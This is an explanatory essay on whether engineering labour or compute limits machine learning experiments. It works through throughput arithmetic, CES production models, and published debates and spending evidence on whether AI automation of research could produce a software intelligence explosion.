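# What limits machine learning experiments: engineering labour or compute?

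## What an experiment needs and what could hold it back

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from data. A training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. Theory gives only rough guidance on which procedures will work, so researchers mostly find out by trying. They change one thing (the data, the shape of the network, or the rule for adjusting the numbers), train one model with the change and another without it, and compare the two.

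Every machine learning experiment needs people to set it up and processors to run it. The processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Researchers measure their use in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. A company that trains large models splits its chips between final training runs for the models it releases, inference (running a trained model, for instance to answer a customer's request), and experiments. Research compute is the processor time that goes to experiments.

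AI assistants can now write and debug code, so it matters in practice whether engineering labour or compute limits experiments. These assistants should let researchers complete more experiments if labour is the limit, but if compute is the limit, experiments will only join the queue for processors sooner. The queue may even get longer, because the assistants run on chips that could have been used for experiments.

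### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if it trained on short documents before long ones. Picking this idea from dozens of candidates takes almost no processor time, but it does take research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and interpreting their results. She also has to decide how large a model to train, since a small model needs less processor time but its results may not hold for larger ones.

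An engineer then writes the code that sorts the documents and feeds them to the model in the new order, and sets up a comparison run that differs only in document order. This might take eight hours. Debugging might take seven more and use a little compute, perhaps 10 GPU-hours of short test runs. Debugging is slow because many mistakes in training code do not crash the program but make the model learn slightly worse, so the engineer has to work out whether the problem is in the code or the idea.

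Once the job is ready, it goes into a queue, where a scheduler (a program that assigns jobs to processors) holds it until enough GPUs are free. Waiting uses no labour or compute, but it delays the result and everything that depends on it. The run then uses 490 GPU-hours for the two models together, which is nearly all the experiment's compute and takes about two and a half days on eight GPUs. The engineer spends three hours during the run launching the job, checking on it and restarting it after a hardware fault, and another two extracting and plotting the measurements. The researcher reads the plots and decides what to try next.

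The experiment needs a total of 20 engineer-hours and 500 GPU-hours. These figures are invented, but the division of work is typical. The 20 hours cover engineering labour, which is the competent but not exceptional work of implementing, debugging, launching and monitoring. They exclude the researcher's own time.

This is a small-scale experiment, meaning that it uses a small fraction of the compute of the largest current training runs. It costs $1,000 at a rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model, an unusually cheap run, at about $5.6 million. A near-frontier experiment uses a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest runs. Much of the disagreement about what limits research arises because some people have small-scale experiments in mind and others have near-frontier ones.

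### Throughput as the smaller of two rates

Experiment throughput is the number of experiments of a given kind that a research group completes in a given time. In the simplest model it is the smaller of two rates:

throughput = min(L / h, C / g)

Here L and C are the engineer hours and GPU-hours available each week, and h and g are the engineer hours and GPU-hours each experiment needs. Ten engineers at 40 hours a week supply 400 hours, enough for 20 experiments of 20 hours each. Sixty-four GPUs running all week supply 64 × 168 = 10,752 GPU-hours, enough for about 21 experiments of 500 GPU-hours each. Labour therefore limits the group to 20 experiments a week, slightly fewer than its compute would allow.

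With the same people and machines, the size of the experiment determines whether engineering labour or compute is the limit. The last column shows the effect of an assistant that halves the engineer hours and uses no compute itself.

| GPU-hours per experiment | Engineers can handle | GPUs can supply | Weekly throughput | Throughput with engineer hours halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20 | 43 | 20 | 40 |
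| 500 | 20 | 21.5 | 20 | 21.5 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Engineering labour limits this group's output when an experiment needs less than about 538 GPU-hours, and compute limits it when an experiment needs more. At 250 GPU-hours per experiment, more than half the GPU time goes unused, and halving the engineers' work on each experiment doubles the output. At 2,000, there are only enough experiments to occupy the engineers for about 108 of their 400 hours, so saving them time doesn't increase output.

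The more engineer time is saved, the smaller the experiments at which processors become the limit. If an assistant cut engineer hours per experiment tenfold, from 20 to two, the group could prepare 200 experiments a week, but it could run them all only if each used less than about 54 GPU-hours. If each used 250 GPU-hours, throughput would be about 2.2 times its original level.

The assistant also uses compute. If it runs on the group's 64 GPUs and uses 50 GPU-hours for each experiment it helps with, halving the engineer hours still raises throughput for the 250-hour experiments from 20 a week to about 36. The 500-hour experiments now need 550 GPU-hours each, so their throughput falls slightly, from 20 a week to 19.5, even though each takes half as much engineering labour.

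These calculations assume that every GPU works all week. Occupancy is the share of GPUs that the scheduler has assigned to jobs. If faults and gaps between jobs left a fifth of the GPU time unassigned, the group could run only 17 experiments of 500 GPU-hours, and compute would become the limit. Utilisation is the share of the assigned GPUs' capacity that a job uses. A badly written data loader can leave eight assigned GPUs mostly idle, and an engineer who fixes it reduces the GPU-hours the experiment needs.

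The min rule cannot represent that repair because it treats the two requirements as fixed. Under the rule, labour and compute are perfect complements, meaning that more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Real groups have some room to trade one for the other. They can use labour to save compute, as with the data loader, or use compute to save labour by launching a broad automatic search over settings that a careful person would have narrowed down by hand. Insofar as such trades work, the inputs are substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one per cent, which is zero under the min rule. They class inputs with an elasticity below 1 as complements and those with an elasticity above 1 as substitutes.

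When engineering labour and compute can substitute for each other, a little more of either usually helps a little. The binding constraint is then the input that would raise output most per unit of extra spending. A group whose GPUs are always full may still do better to hire engineers than to buy more GPUs, if engineers are cheap relative to the chips they would help use more efficiently.

Throughput also measures only the number of experiments, not their value. A group with few good ideas could run its 20 experiments a week and learn very little.

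### How the dispute took shape

In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved her median date for transformative AI (roughly, AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, 2022). Part of her reasoning was that AI would only need to automate most tasks in machine learning research and engineering, enough to speed up AI progress many times over.

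One commenter disputed the assumption that human labour is the limit by a large factor, arguing that compute already constrained even many small experiments. The commenter cited two recent record scores. Google's Minerva set one on a collection of competition mathematics problems by training an existing giant model further, using known techniques. Chinchilla set the other on a broad multiple-choice exam. It had the same design and roughly the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, and differed in settings that its makers chose through careful but conventional analysis. Both models combined fairly simple ideas with enormous compute. The commenter agreed that labour limits the specialised work of making large training runs faster.

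The fuller exchange took place around January 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated AI, under the post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked the post's author to imagine an AI system that could do the great majority of a research engineer's job at a company such as OpenAI, raising productivity as much as if the human staff worked ten times faster. He thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that an AI company would have this by January 2027. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, replied that compute, not software engineers' hours, limits machine learning experiments.

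Ruthenis expected that the leading companies had no spare processors for ten times as many small experiments, because their research compute was already busy around the clock. He cited the trouble that OpenAI's Superalignment team, a safety group, had in getting its share of compute as a sign of this. Part of that claim can be checked against records of cluster use. Another participant objected that small experiments do not need one huge data centre, since a company could rent time on some of the millions of suitable chips in ordinary facilities around the world. On this view, the constraint on experiments of that size was money.

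Ruthenis also argued from company spending. AI companies have vast sums of money, so if a shortage of competent engineers held them back, they would already have hired enough to end it. He added that universities and open-source projects supply many more capable juniors who try out ideas and publish what they find. Company spending is relevant evidence, but Greenblatt replied that the argument considers the wrong kind of engineer. A company that wouldn't hire one more person at today's wage might still benefit greatly from engineers who cost almost nothing, work day and night and are ten times faster. He put particular weight on speed. The design of one experiment often depends on the result of the last, so ten people working at normal speed can't finish a series of experiments as quickly as one person working ten times as fast.

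The two sides disagreed about the value of small experiments. Ruthenis cited a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that 95 per cent of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly, though another reader noted that the remark dated from 2017. Ruthenis argued that techniques that help a small model often do nothing for a large one, and that some techniques that transform a large model show no promise in a small one. His example was training models by rewarding correct answers that they reach through written-out reasoning. A model as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would almost never reach a correct answer, so it would have nothing to learn from.

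Even a technique that carries over must fit with the rest of the system. One improvement may need the model's internal values in one representation, while another, which speeds up training on a particular chip, needs them in a different one. Somebody then has to drop one or find a clever way to reconcile them, and Ruthenis thought only senior researchers who understand the whole system could do that. Another participant thought the published comparisons of old and new algorithms contradicted his view of whether techniques carry over, which is a question for the scaling studies.

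Greenblatt replied that running more small experiments was only part of what he had in mind. Engineers also rewrite experiments to use less compute and build tools that make later ones easier to launch. In the worked example's terms, they lower both g and h, so fast, cheap engineering would ease the compute limit somewhat even where compute is the bottleneck.

Ruthenis's remaining objection was that AI engineers would use up part of the compute budget, so it might be cheaper to leave the manual work to humans. Greenblatt agreed that they would use some of the budget but disputed how much. He roughly estimated that a team of AI assistants would cost about as much as human salaries, and noted that salaries also use money that could have bought compute. In reply, another commenter put the question more sharply: for the same GPU time, would many unreliable researchers with one good GPU each achieve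 more than a few excellent ones with tens of thousands of GPUs to themselves for months?

Part of the disagreement came from two quantities that are easy to confuse. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's output, with compute held fixed. Research speed-up is the factor by which overall algorithmic progress accelerates, with all bottlenecks included. Greenblatt's tenfold figure referred to research labour. He thought it plausible, though somewhat unlikely, that compute was so scarce that even a large increase in labour would barely speed up progress, but he said this was separate from the point he was arguing. He claimed that most research labour is engineering. He reported that people with relevant experience mostly told him that research taste matters somewhat but is common enough, and that fast execution matters at least as much.

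Ruthenis acknowledged the distinction but disagreed with the narrower claim too. He divided the labour into routine engineering, harder systems design, inventing new ideas, and senior staff's decisions about which lines to pursue. Those decisions depend on the senior researchers' thinking and conversation, the results of the major experiments they order, and the supply of ideas not yet tried at scale. Faster engineering could deliver the results sooner but would not speed up the thinking. He granted a doubling of labour productivity, whereas Greenblatt spoke of a factor of ten.

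Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, applies here. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s) times faster. A footnote to *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* considers the case where AI can take over half of a person's tasks. Speeding up that half tenfold makes the person 1.8 times as productive, and speeding it up a thousandfold still makes them less than twice as productive. In the later discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a participant used the rule to argue that AI research could speed up at most 100-fold if AI gives little help with even 1 per cent of the workload. The participant called this oversimplified, because choosing experiments extremely well could make up for some of the slow steps.

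More careful versions of both positions have since appeared. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out the compute objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in order to argue against it. Sceptics argue that machine learning is empirical, that experiments take compute, and that past a certain point it makes no difference how many artificial researchers are working on them. Five researchers at leading AI companies, interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), also thought compute for experiments was likely to be a bottleneck.

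*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports the labour view with a thought experiment about companies that have the same total compute but very different workforces. Most people would expect a company with fewer and weaker staff, and far less time to think, to progress much more slowly than a normal one. By the same reasoning, a company with 50 times the normal workforce, all of them world-class, and 50 times as long to work should progress much faster; the paper's best guess is about 20 times as fast. Its other argument is that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, which makes it doubtful that labour and compute are useful only within a narrow range of proportions. A critic replied that the scarce resource is near-frontier experiments, whose number did not grow along with total compute because the scale of frontier experiments grew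 too.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, has argued for the labour view from his own work, as The Decoder reports in *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He had spent months tuning a training setup for a GPT-2 model by hand. An AI agent running overnight found adjustments he had overlooked, some of which affected one another in ways a person would easily miss. He concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop, at least where success can be measured objectively. His model was small by current standards and each trial took little compute, so his case falls near the top row of the table above, where engineers' time is the limit.

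## Models of how labour and compute combine

The minimum rule leaves no room for trading engineers' time against processor time. Economists who want to allow for such trades usually start from the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, in which a single number sets how well one input can stand in for the other:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

*Y* is output, *K* is research compute and *L* is labour, each measured as a multiple of its present level, so that all three equal 1 today. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. From today's levels, 1 per cent more compute raises output by *a* per cent, and 1 per cent more labour raises it by (1 − *a*) per cent. The exponent *r* sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 / (1 − *r*). Labour and compute are complements if *r* is negative and substitutes if it is positive.

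Two simpler rules are limiting cases of the formula. As r approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), because the logarithm of Y approaches a weighted average of the logarithms of K and L. Each extra 1 per cent of labour then raises output by the same percentage, however much labour there already is. As r falls towards minus infinity, the term for the scarcer input becomes much larger than the other, and Y approaches the smaller of K and L, as in the minimum rule.

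When r is negative and compute stays fixed, adding labour can raise output only up to a ceiling. As labour grows without limit, L^r shrinks to zero and output approaches a^(1/r) times K. The table gives output as a multiple of today's, with a = 0.5 and compute fixed.

| Labour | r = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | r = −0.2 | r = −0.4 | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1 |
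| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | about 6 | 1 |

Increasing engineering labour tenfold gives similar results for all three values of r, although their ceilings range from about 6 to infinity. Much of the argument about r therefore doesn't matter for predicting the effect of such an increase, provided the strict minimum is wrong. For the same reason, we can learn little about the ceiling from modest changes in labour.

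Compute's weight matters more than r over this range. With r at −0.4, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by 3.6 if compute's weight is one third, but by only 1.8 if it is two thirds. Setting the weight at 0.5 is therefore a substantial assumption.

### Epoch's ceiling and Davidson's replies

The best-known use of the formula concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Here Y is the pace of software progress, not the number of experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argued that if experiments and insight are complements, this acceleration would last only until compute ran short. Tom Davidson quotes and answers this argument in a note for Forethought.

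Epoch said it knew of no good estimate of r for AI research, so it used one for US manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in that sector at 0.7, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that any software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was unsure how Epoch reached that figure, but he reconstructed the reasoning from the ceiling of about 6 that this r implies. He had also heard that economists' estimates of r run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

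Davidson accepts the arithmetic but disputes the value of −0.4 for r, which is borrowed from economic estimates. He points out that these estimates are messy and usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't show that the true value is higher. His point about the kind of labour does show this, because the economic estimates cover additional workers, whereas AI could also supply workers who are smarter or think faster, and these probably benefit research more than they benefit a factory.

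He also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to give values of r closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggested a reason in 2003. A firm that suddenly gains workers can't use them well with its existing equipment, but over time it invents methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and designing each one more carefully. Repairs like the one to the data loader make this plausible, but Jones's hypothesis doesn't settle how far such savings can go, which is an empirical question.

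Another reply is to define K as effective compute rather than the amount of hardware. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so K and the ceiling both rise without new hardware. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, but whether that is true depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

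Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given all that unlimited labour could do to improve experiments. He therefore expects r to lie between −0.2 and 0. Because he infers r from his judgement about the ceiling, the argument has little force for anyone who doesn't share that judgement, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His remaining argument is that AI could improve by several routes, such as better data or better software around existing models, and a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to stop progress.

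His final estimate is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. He also thinks the choice between r = −0.2 and r = 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, it appears to matter sooner, since with a thousandfold increase in labour the Cobb-Douglas function (r = 0) already gives three times as much output as r = −0.2.

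### Bob and the choice of starting point

Greenblatt objected that this use of the formula rests on an unstated assumption about the current state of research. He imagined a company with the same compute as a real one but a single researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee but thinks ten times more slowly. If Bob set his own output to 1, a to 0.5 and r to −0.4, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make research only about six times faster. Real companies with ordinary human staff already work far more than six times as fast as Bob.

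The same reasoning fails in the other direction. A company with a full staff but only a man with an abacus to do its computing would conclude that modern GPUs could speed up its work only about sixfold.

Bob uses the wrong weight. If a real company where a is 0.5 and r is −0.4 has its labour cut 10,000-fold, the formula gives about one 1,900th of the original output, and compute's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.02 at Bob's position. The ceiling is then more than 10,000 times Bob's output. The formula can therefore describe both companies, but only if Bob uses a different weight. Anyone who sets a to 0.5 for today's companies is assuming that they happen to be at the point where labour and compute matter equally.

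If r is strongly negative, it would be quite a coincidence for labour and compute to be balanced now. Greenblatt estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, while the number of people working on frontier AI had grown by three or four. If the inputs are balanced now, r is −0.4, and the ratio of compute to labour has grown 10,000-fold, then 1 per cent more labour at the start of the period would have raised the pace of progress by only about 0.02 per cent. Greenblatt doubted that extra researchers were nearly useless then. With r at −0.2, the figure is 0.14 per cent, which is easier to believe, so this history is evidence mainly against the lower values of r.

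He added that if labour and compute are complements, companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but they appear to be spending a larger one. A proper test has to compare the mix of inputs with their relative prices. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to do this with company data.

Davidson defended the starting point by arguing that neither input can be close to useless at present, because companies pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more compute. Bob's employer, by contrast, would probably pay nothing for extra GPUs, because Bob couldn't use the ones he had. This reasonably supports a weight somewhere in the middle, but gives little reason to choose one third over two thirds. Davidson accepted the historical argument against the simple model and moved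 further towards values of r above −0.2. He thought that argument was weaker if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown much less than compute.

Greenblatt also suggested that a sceptic could defend the ceiling with an asymmetric model, in which more compute always speeds up research but labour multiplies the result only up to some cap. Such a model would avoid the abacus problem. It would also imply that if labour and compute grow in step, further labour eventually becomes worthless, which Greenblatt found somewhat wild. Davidson disagreed, because the largest training runs grow along with compute, and researchers may eventually learn nothing from experiments that are tiny by comparison.

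### From slower staff to faster staff

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, also written mainly by Greenblatt, is the thought experiment about companies with equal compute and unequal workforces. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none of them better than NormalCorp's median, and a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all world-class, and 50 years.

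Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should speed up progress at least tenfold.

The steps in headcount are deliberately unequal, fivefold down and fiftyfold up, because people get in one another's way as a workforce grows. Greenblatt raises the headcount ratio to the power 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger one, and both results are a little over 3. Multiplying by the fiftyfold difference in time gives roughly a 150-fold change in effective labour in each direction, ignoring staff quality.

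The CES formula can be used to test whether increasing labour 150-fold must raise output by the same factor that cutting it 150-fold lowers output. With a = 0.5 and r = 0, output falls 12-fold with the cut and rises 12-fold with the increase. Lowering r to −0.2 makes the fall 22-fold and the rise only 6.7-fold. With r = −0.4, output falls 36-fold and rises only about fourfold. A person can therefore consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopelessly slow and that AutomatedCorp would be only four times faster than NormalCorp. Inferring the effect of faster staff from the effect of slower staff requires an r near zero, or a present-day company with more compute than its staff can use well.

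Greenblatt anticipates this objection with the example of a wheat field, where a hundredfold cut in water ruins the crop but a hundredfold increase adds little. He doubts that AI research works this way, partly because research compute has grown since 2012. Companies also can't simply pay for much faster or better people, so there is little reason to think they have reached the point where more labour stops helping.

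He also uses a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans, whose best researchers match our median ones, and who have as much compute as we do. Human companies would be far ahead of theirs, so an alien sceptic who argued that faster researchers would barely help would be wrong. We may be in the aliens' position unless we have independent evidence that our own labour is near some limit.

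Davidson thinks there is such evidence. The aliens would lack the time to write code for all the experiments their chips could run, so they wouldn't ask for more compute, whereas human researchers do. But he concedes that slow researchers could still use spare compute to search automatically over model designs or to run every experiment at large scale. He thinks the alien example is probably the strongest argument against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments, though not a decisive one.

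The comparison has other imbalances, most of which Greenblatt lists. A week is so short that SlowCorp would spend much of it getting started. Losing the best researchers may also slow progress more than hiring many equally good ones would speed it up. Both make SlowCorp's slowdown larger than AutomatedCorp's speedup, so the thought experiment alone doesn't justify the conclusion "at least tenfold". AutomatedCorp's staff also run on its own chips, and Greenblatt assumes that they use a fifth of its compute.

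### Experiment throughput in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses CES formulas in forecasting when AI will automate AI research. It separates coding from research taste, and its "experiment throughput" variable depends on coding labour and experiment compute.

The calculation begins with individual coding tasks. For each one, the model adds human labour to the work of AI systems, which depends on the compute they receive and their efficiency at the task. It then combines the tasks with r = −2, so that plenty of labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. Next it takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, as a discount for work done in parallel. Experiment compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65. With C for experiment compute and L for total coding labour, the last step is:

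throughput = [a(C^0.65)^r + (1 − a)(L^0.5)^r]^(1/r), with r about −0.155

Suppose AI systems do half of the coding tasks in unlimited quantities. The human coders move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labour. With r = −2, total coding labour rises by a factor of 2.8. The square root reduces this to 1.7, and with an illustrative weight of 0.5, throughput rises by about 30 per cent. Amdahl's law alone would allow throughput to double. Most of the reduction comes from the square root and compute's weight in the final formula, and hardly any from the value of r.

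This throughput is something like the useful output of a set of experiments, rather than a count of them. It allows for duplicated effort and for results that arrive too late to guide the next experiment. A group with ten times the engineers and ten times the GPUs could run ten times as many experiments of the same size, but the formula with a weight of 0.5 gives a less than fourfold increase in throughput. An assistant could therefore raise the number of small experiments considerably while raising the model's throughput only a little.

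AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The throughput values come from estimates, including survey answers, of what would happen if human researchers had, for example, unlimited coding labour or ten times the compute. The modellers' 90 per cent range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the present rate, which covers nearly every position in the argument between Epoch and Davidson.

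In the simulations, further improvements in coding matter less and less because experiment compute runs short. Research taste isn't subject to this limit because it multiplies throughput. How a model represents these bottlenecks can greatly affect its forecast. With median parameters, the group's earlier model forecast a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while the new one forecasts it in 2032, mostly because it treats the automation of AI research differently.

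The model could instead underestimate progress because it doesn't let a project with abundant labour switch to research that needs less compute. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gives this as one reason he expects faster progress after full automation than the model predicts. Jones proposed the same kind of switch to explain the higher long-run estimates.

### Rules with fixed exponents

Greenblatt's own rule of thumb is that the research speed-up is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a Cobb-Douglas function with slightly more weight on labour. This form puts no ceiling on the speed-up from adding labour alone. With compute fixed, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress, and doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. The case for this form is the history he used against Epoch. Labour and compute have grown at very different rates for over a decade and both still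 seem valuable, as one would expect if r is near zero. However, that history doesn't determine the exponents.

Other exponents lead to different conclusions. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, also consider a Cobb-Douglas function but give compute an exponent of about two thirds. Ten times the labour then yields only about 2.2 times the progress.

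Their figures for AI companies show how much this matters for runaway progress. They put annual logarithmic growth at about 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for labour, so total research input grows at about 1.15. Software efficiency grows at about 1.1. So each 1 per cent increase in research input has come with a nearly 1 per cent increase in efficiency, close to the level at which software progress could sustain itself. But better software supplies more AI labour and no more chips. With an exponent of one third on labour, the return falls by about two thirds, to well below 1, and progress would slow down. Compute can therefore be a bottleneck even when r is not negative, as in the Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling.

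Faster engineering speeds up AI progress as a whole even less, because engineering is only part of research labour and AI also improves when companies use more compute for training. Greenblatt estimated, on somewhat generous assumptions, that doubling engineers' speed would multiply the pace of overall AI progress by 1.2, and quadrupling their speed would multiply it by 1.5.

### Cunningham and colleagues on experiment bottlenecks

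In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work directly with elasticities rather than choosing a production function. They argue that nobody yet knows how human researchers, AI systems and experimental compute combine, because that depends on how humans and AI systems differ and on how much extra intelligence helps. To judge the present situation, it is enough to know how strongly research effort responds to a small improvement in AI.

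Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1: the gain in algorithms from more research effort, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. Experimental compute affects the second number. If AI capability and experimental compute are strong complements, each further improvement in AI adds less to research effort unless companies also buy more compute for experiments, so the condition can hold for a while and then fail.

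Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the model only roughly. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. They set the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Acceleration then becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

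For comparison, they spread a fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported from using AI over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 per cent per point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. The figure also describes people's productivity, and the effect on total research effort should be smaller because labour is only part of that effort. Correcting for both moves the estimate further below the threshold, although they expect the response to rise as AI improves.

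They list a shortage of experimental compute among the best arguments against acceleration, but they say existing estimates of how well labour can replace compute are inconclusive. It is also unclear whether larger training runs need larger experiments. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of them list experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks and say the evidence is not overwhelming for any bottleneck.

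In the most direct test they propose, companies would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

Company accounts could provide another check. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses inputs to minimise cost, the share of its research budget spent on an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. Under Greenblatt's rule, such a company would spend about 55 per cent on labour, human and artificial together. With an exponent of two thirds on compute, it would spend about a third on labour.

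## What companies spend on researchers and on compute

A company that minimises cost shifts spending between engineers and processors until an extra dollar spent on either would add the same amount of output. At that point neither input is the binding constraint, and labour's share of the research budget shows how strongly output responds to a small increase in labour.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Salaries made up 41 per cent of that total. If OpenAI had divided its spending so that an extra dollar bought as much research whether it went to labour or compute, 1 per cent more labour would have cost $7 million and raised research output by 0.41 per cent. One per cent more compute would have cost $10 million and raised output by 0.59 per cent. Either way, an extra $1 million would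 have bought about 0.06 per cent more research.

These figures hold only for small changes. Two companies with identical budgets could have very different elasticities of substitution, so one year's accounts are not enough to predict what would happen if labour became ten times as plentiful.

The reasoning also assumes that a company can quickly buy as much of either input as it wants at the going price, but AI companies often can't. Much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic also linked its recent results to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute this year partly reflects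 last year's forecasts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took on $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

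When a company can't get all the chips it wants at the going price, an extra dollar of compute is worth more than a dollar to it, so compute's share of spending understates how much compute matters. Limits on hiring distort labour's share in the same way. Anthropic's spending could understate the value of compute by a lot. The company manages its chips as one pool, and in the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion on serving them. A chip moved from research to serving customers might therefore earn several times its cost, although the next customers would probably pay less than the average one. Anthropic still kept most of its compute for research, training and internal use, so it presumably values research compute well above its price.

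### How the mix changed as prices changed

The elasticity of substitution can be estimated from changes in the mix of inputs over several years, but not from a single budget. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If companies then use ten times as much compute per worker, the elasticity is 1 and each input's share of spending stays the same. If they use more, the elasticity is above 1 and compute's share grows.

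Whitfill and Wu turned this into a regression:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the cost of a worker and p is the price of a unit of computation. The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution. The data are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The fitted equation has a separate constant for each company, which removes lasting differences between them. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and there is no ceiling on what extra labour could achieve.

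They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that it could pay for, which they took to be proportional to research compute divided by training compute. With T for training compute, the equation becomes:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 allowing for errors in the data). A negative elasticity is impossible in Whitfill and Wu's model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for the strict minimum rule. If σ is zero, a software-only intelligence explosion could happen only if ideas became so much easier to find as algorithms improved that human researchers alone could set one off. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

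Adding the size of the largest training runs reverses the result because it changes the unit of purchase from a computation to a near-frontier experiment. The price of a computation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. A buyer who spends a larger share on something as it gets cheaper is using it in place of other things. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest runs grow a thousandfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size costs a hundred times as much. Companies therefore spent a larger share on near-frontier experiments as those experiments became more expensive, as they would if they couldn't replace them with labour.

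The same purchases can support the conclusion that engineering labour limits experiments or that compute does, depending on whether an experiment of a fixed size stays useful as the largest models grow, which spending data can't show.

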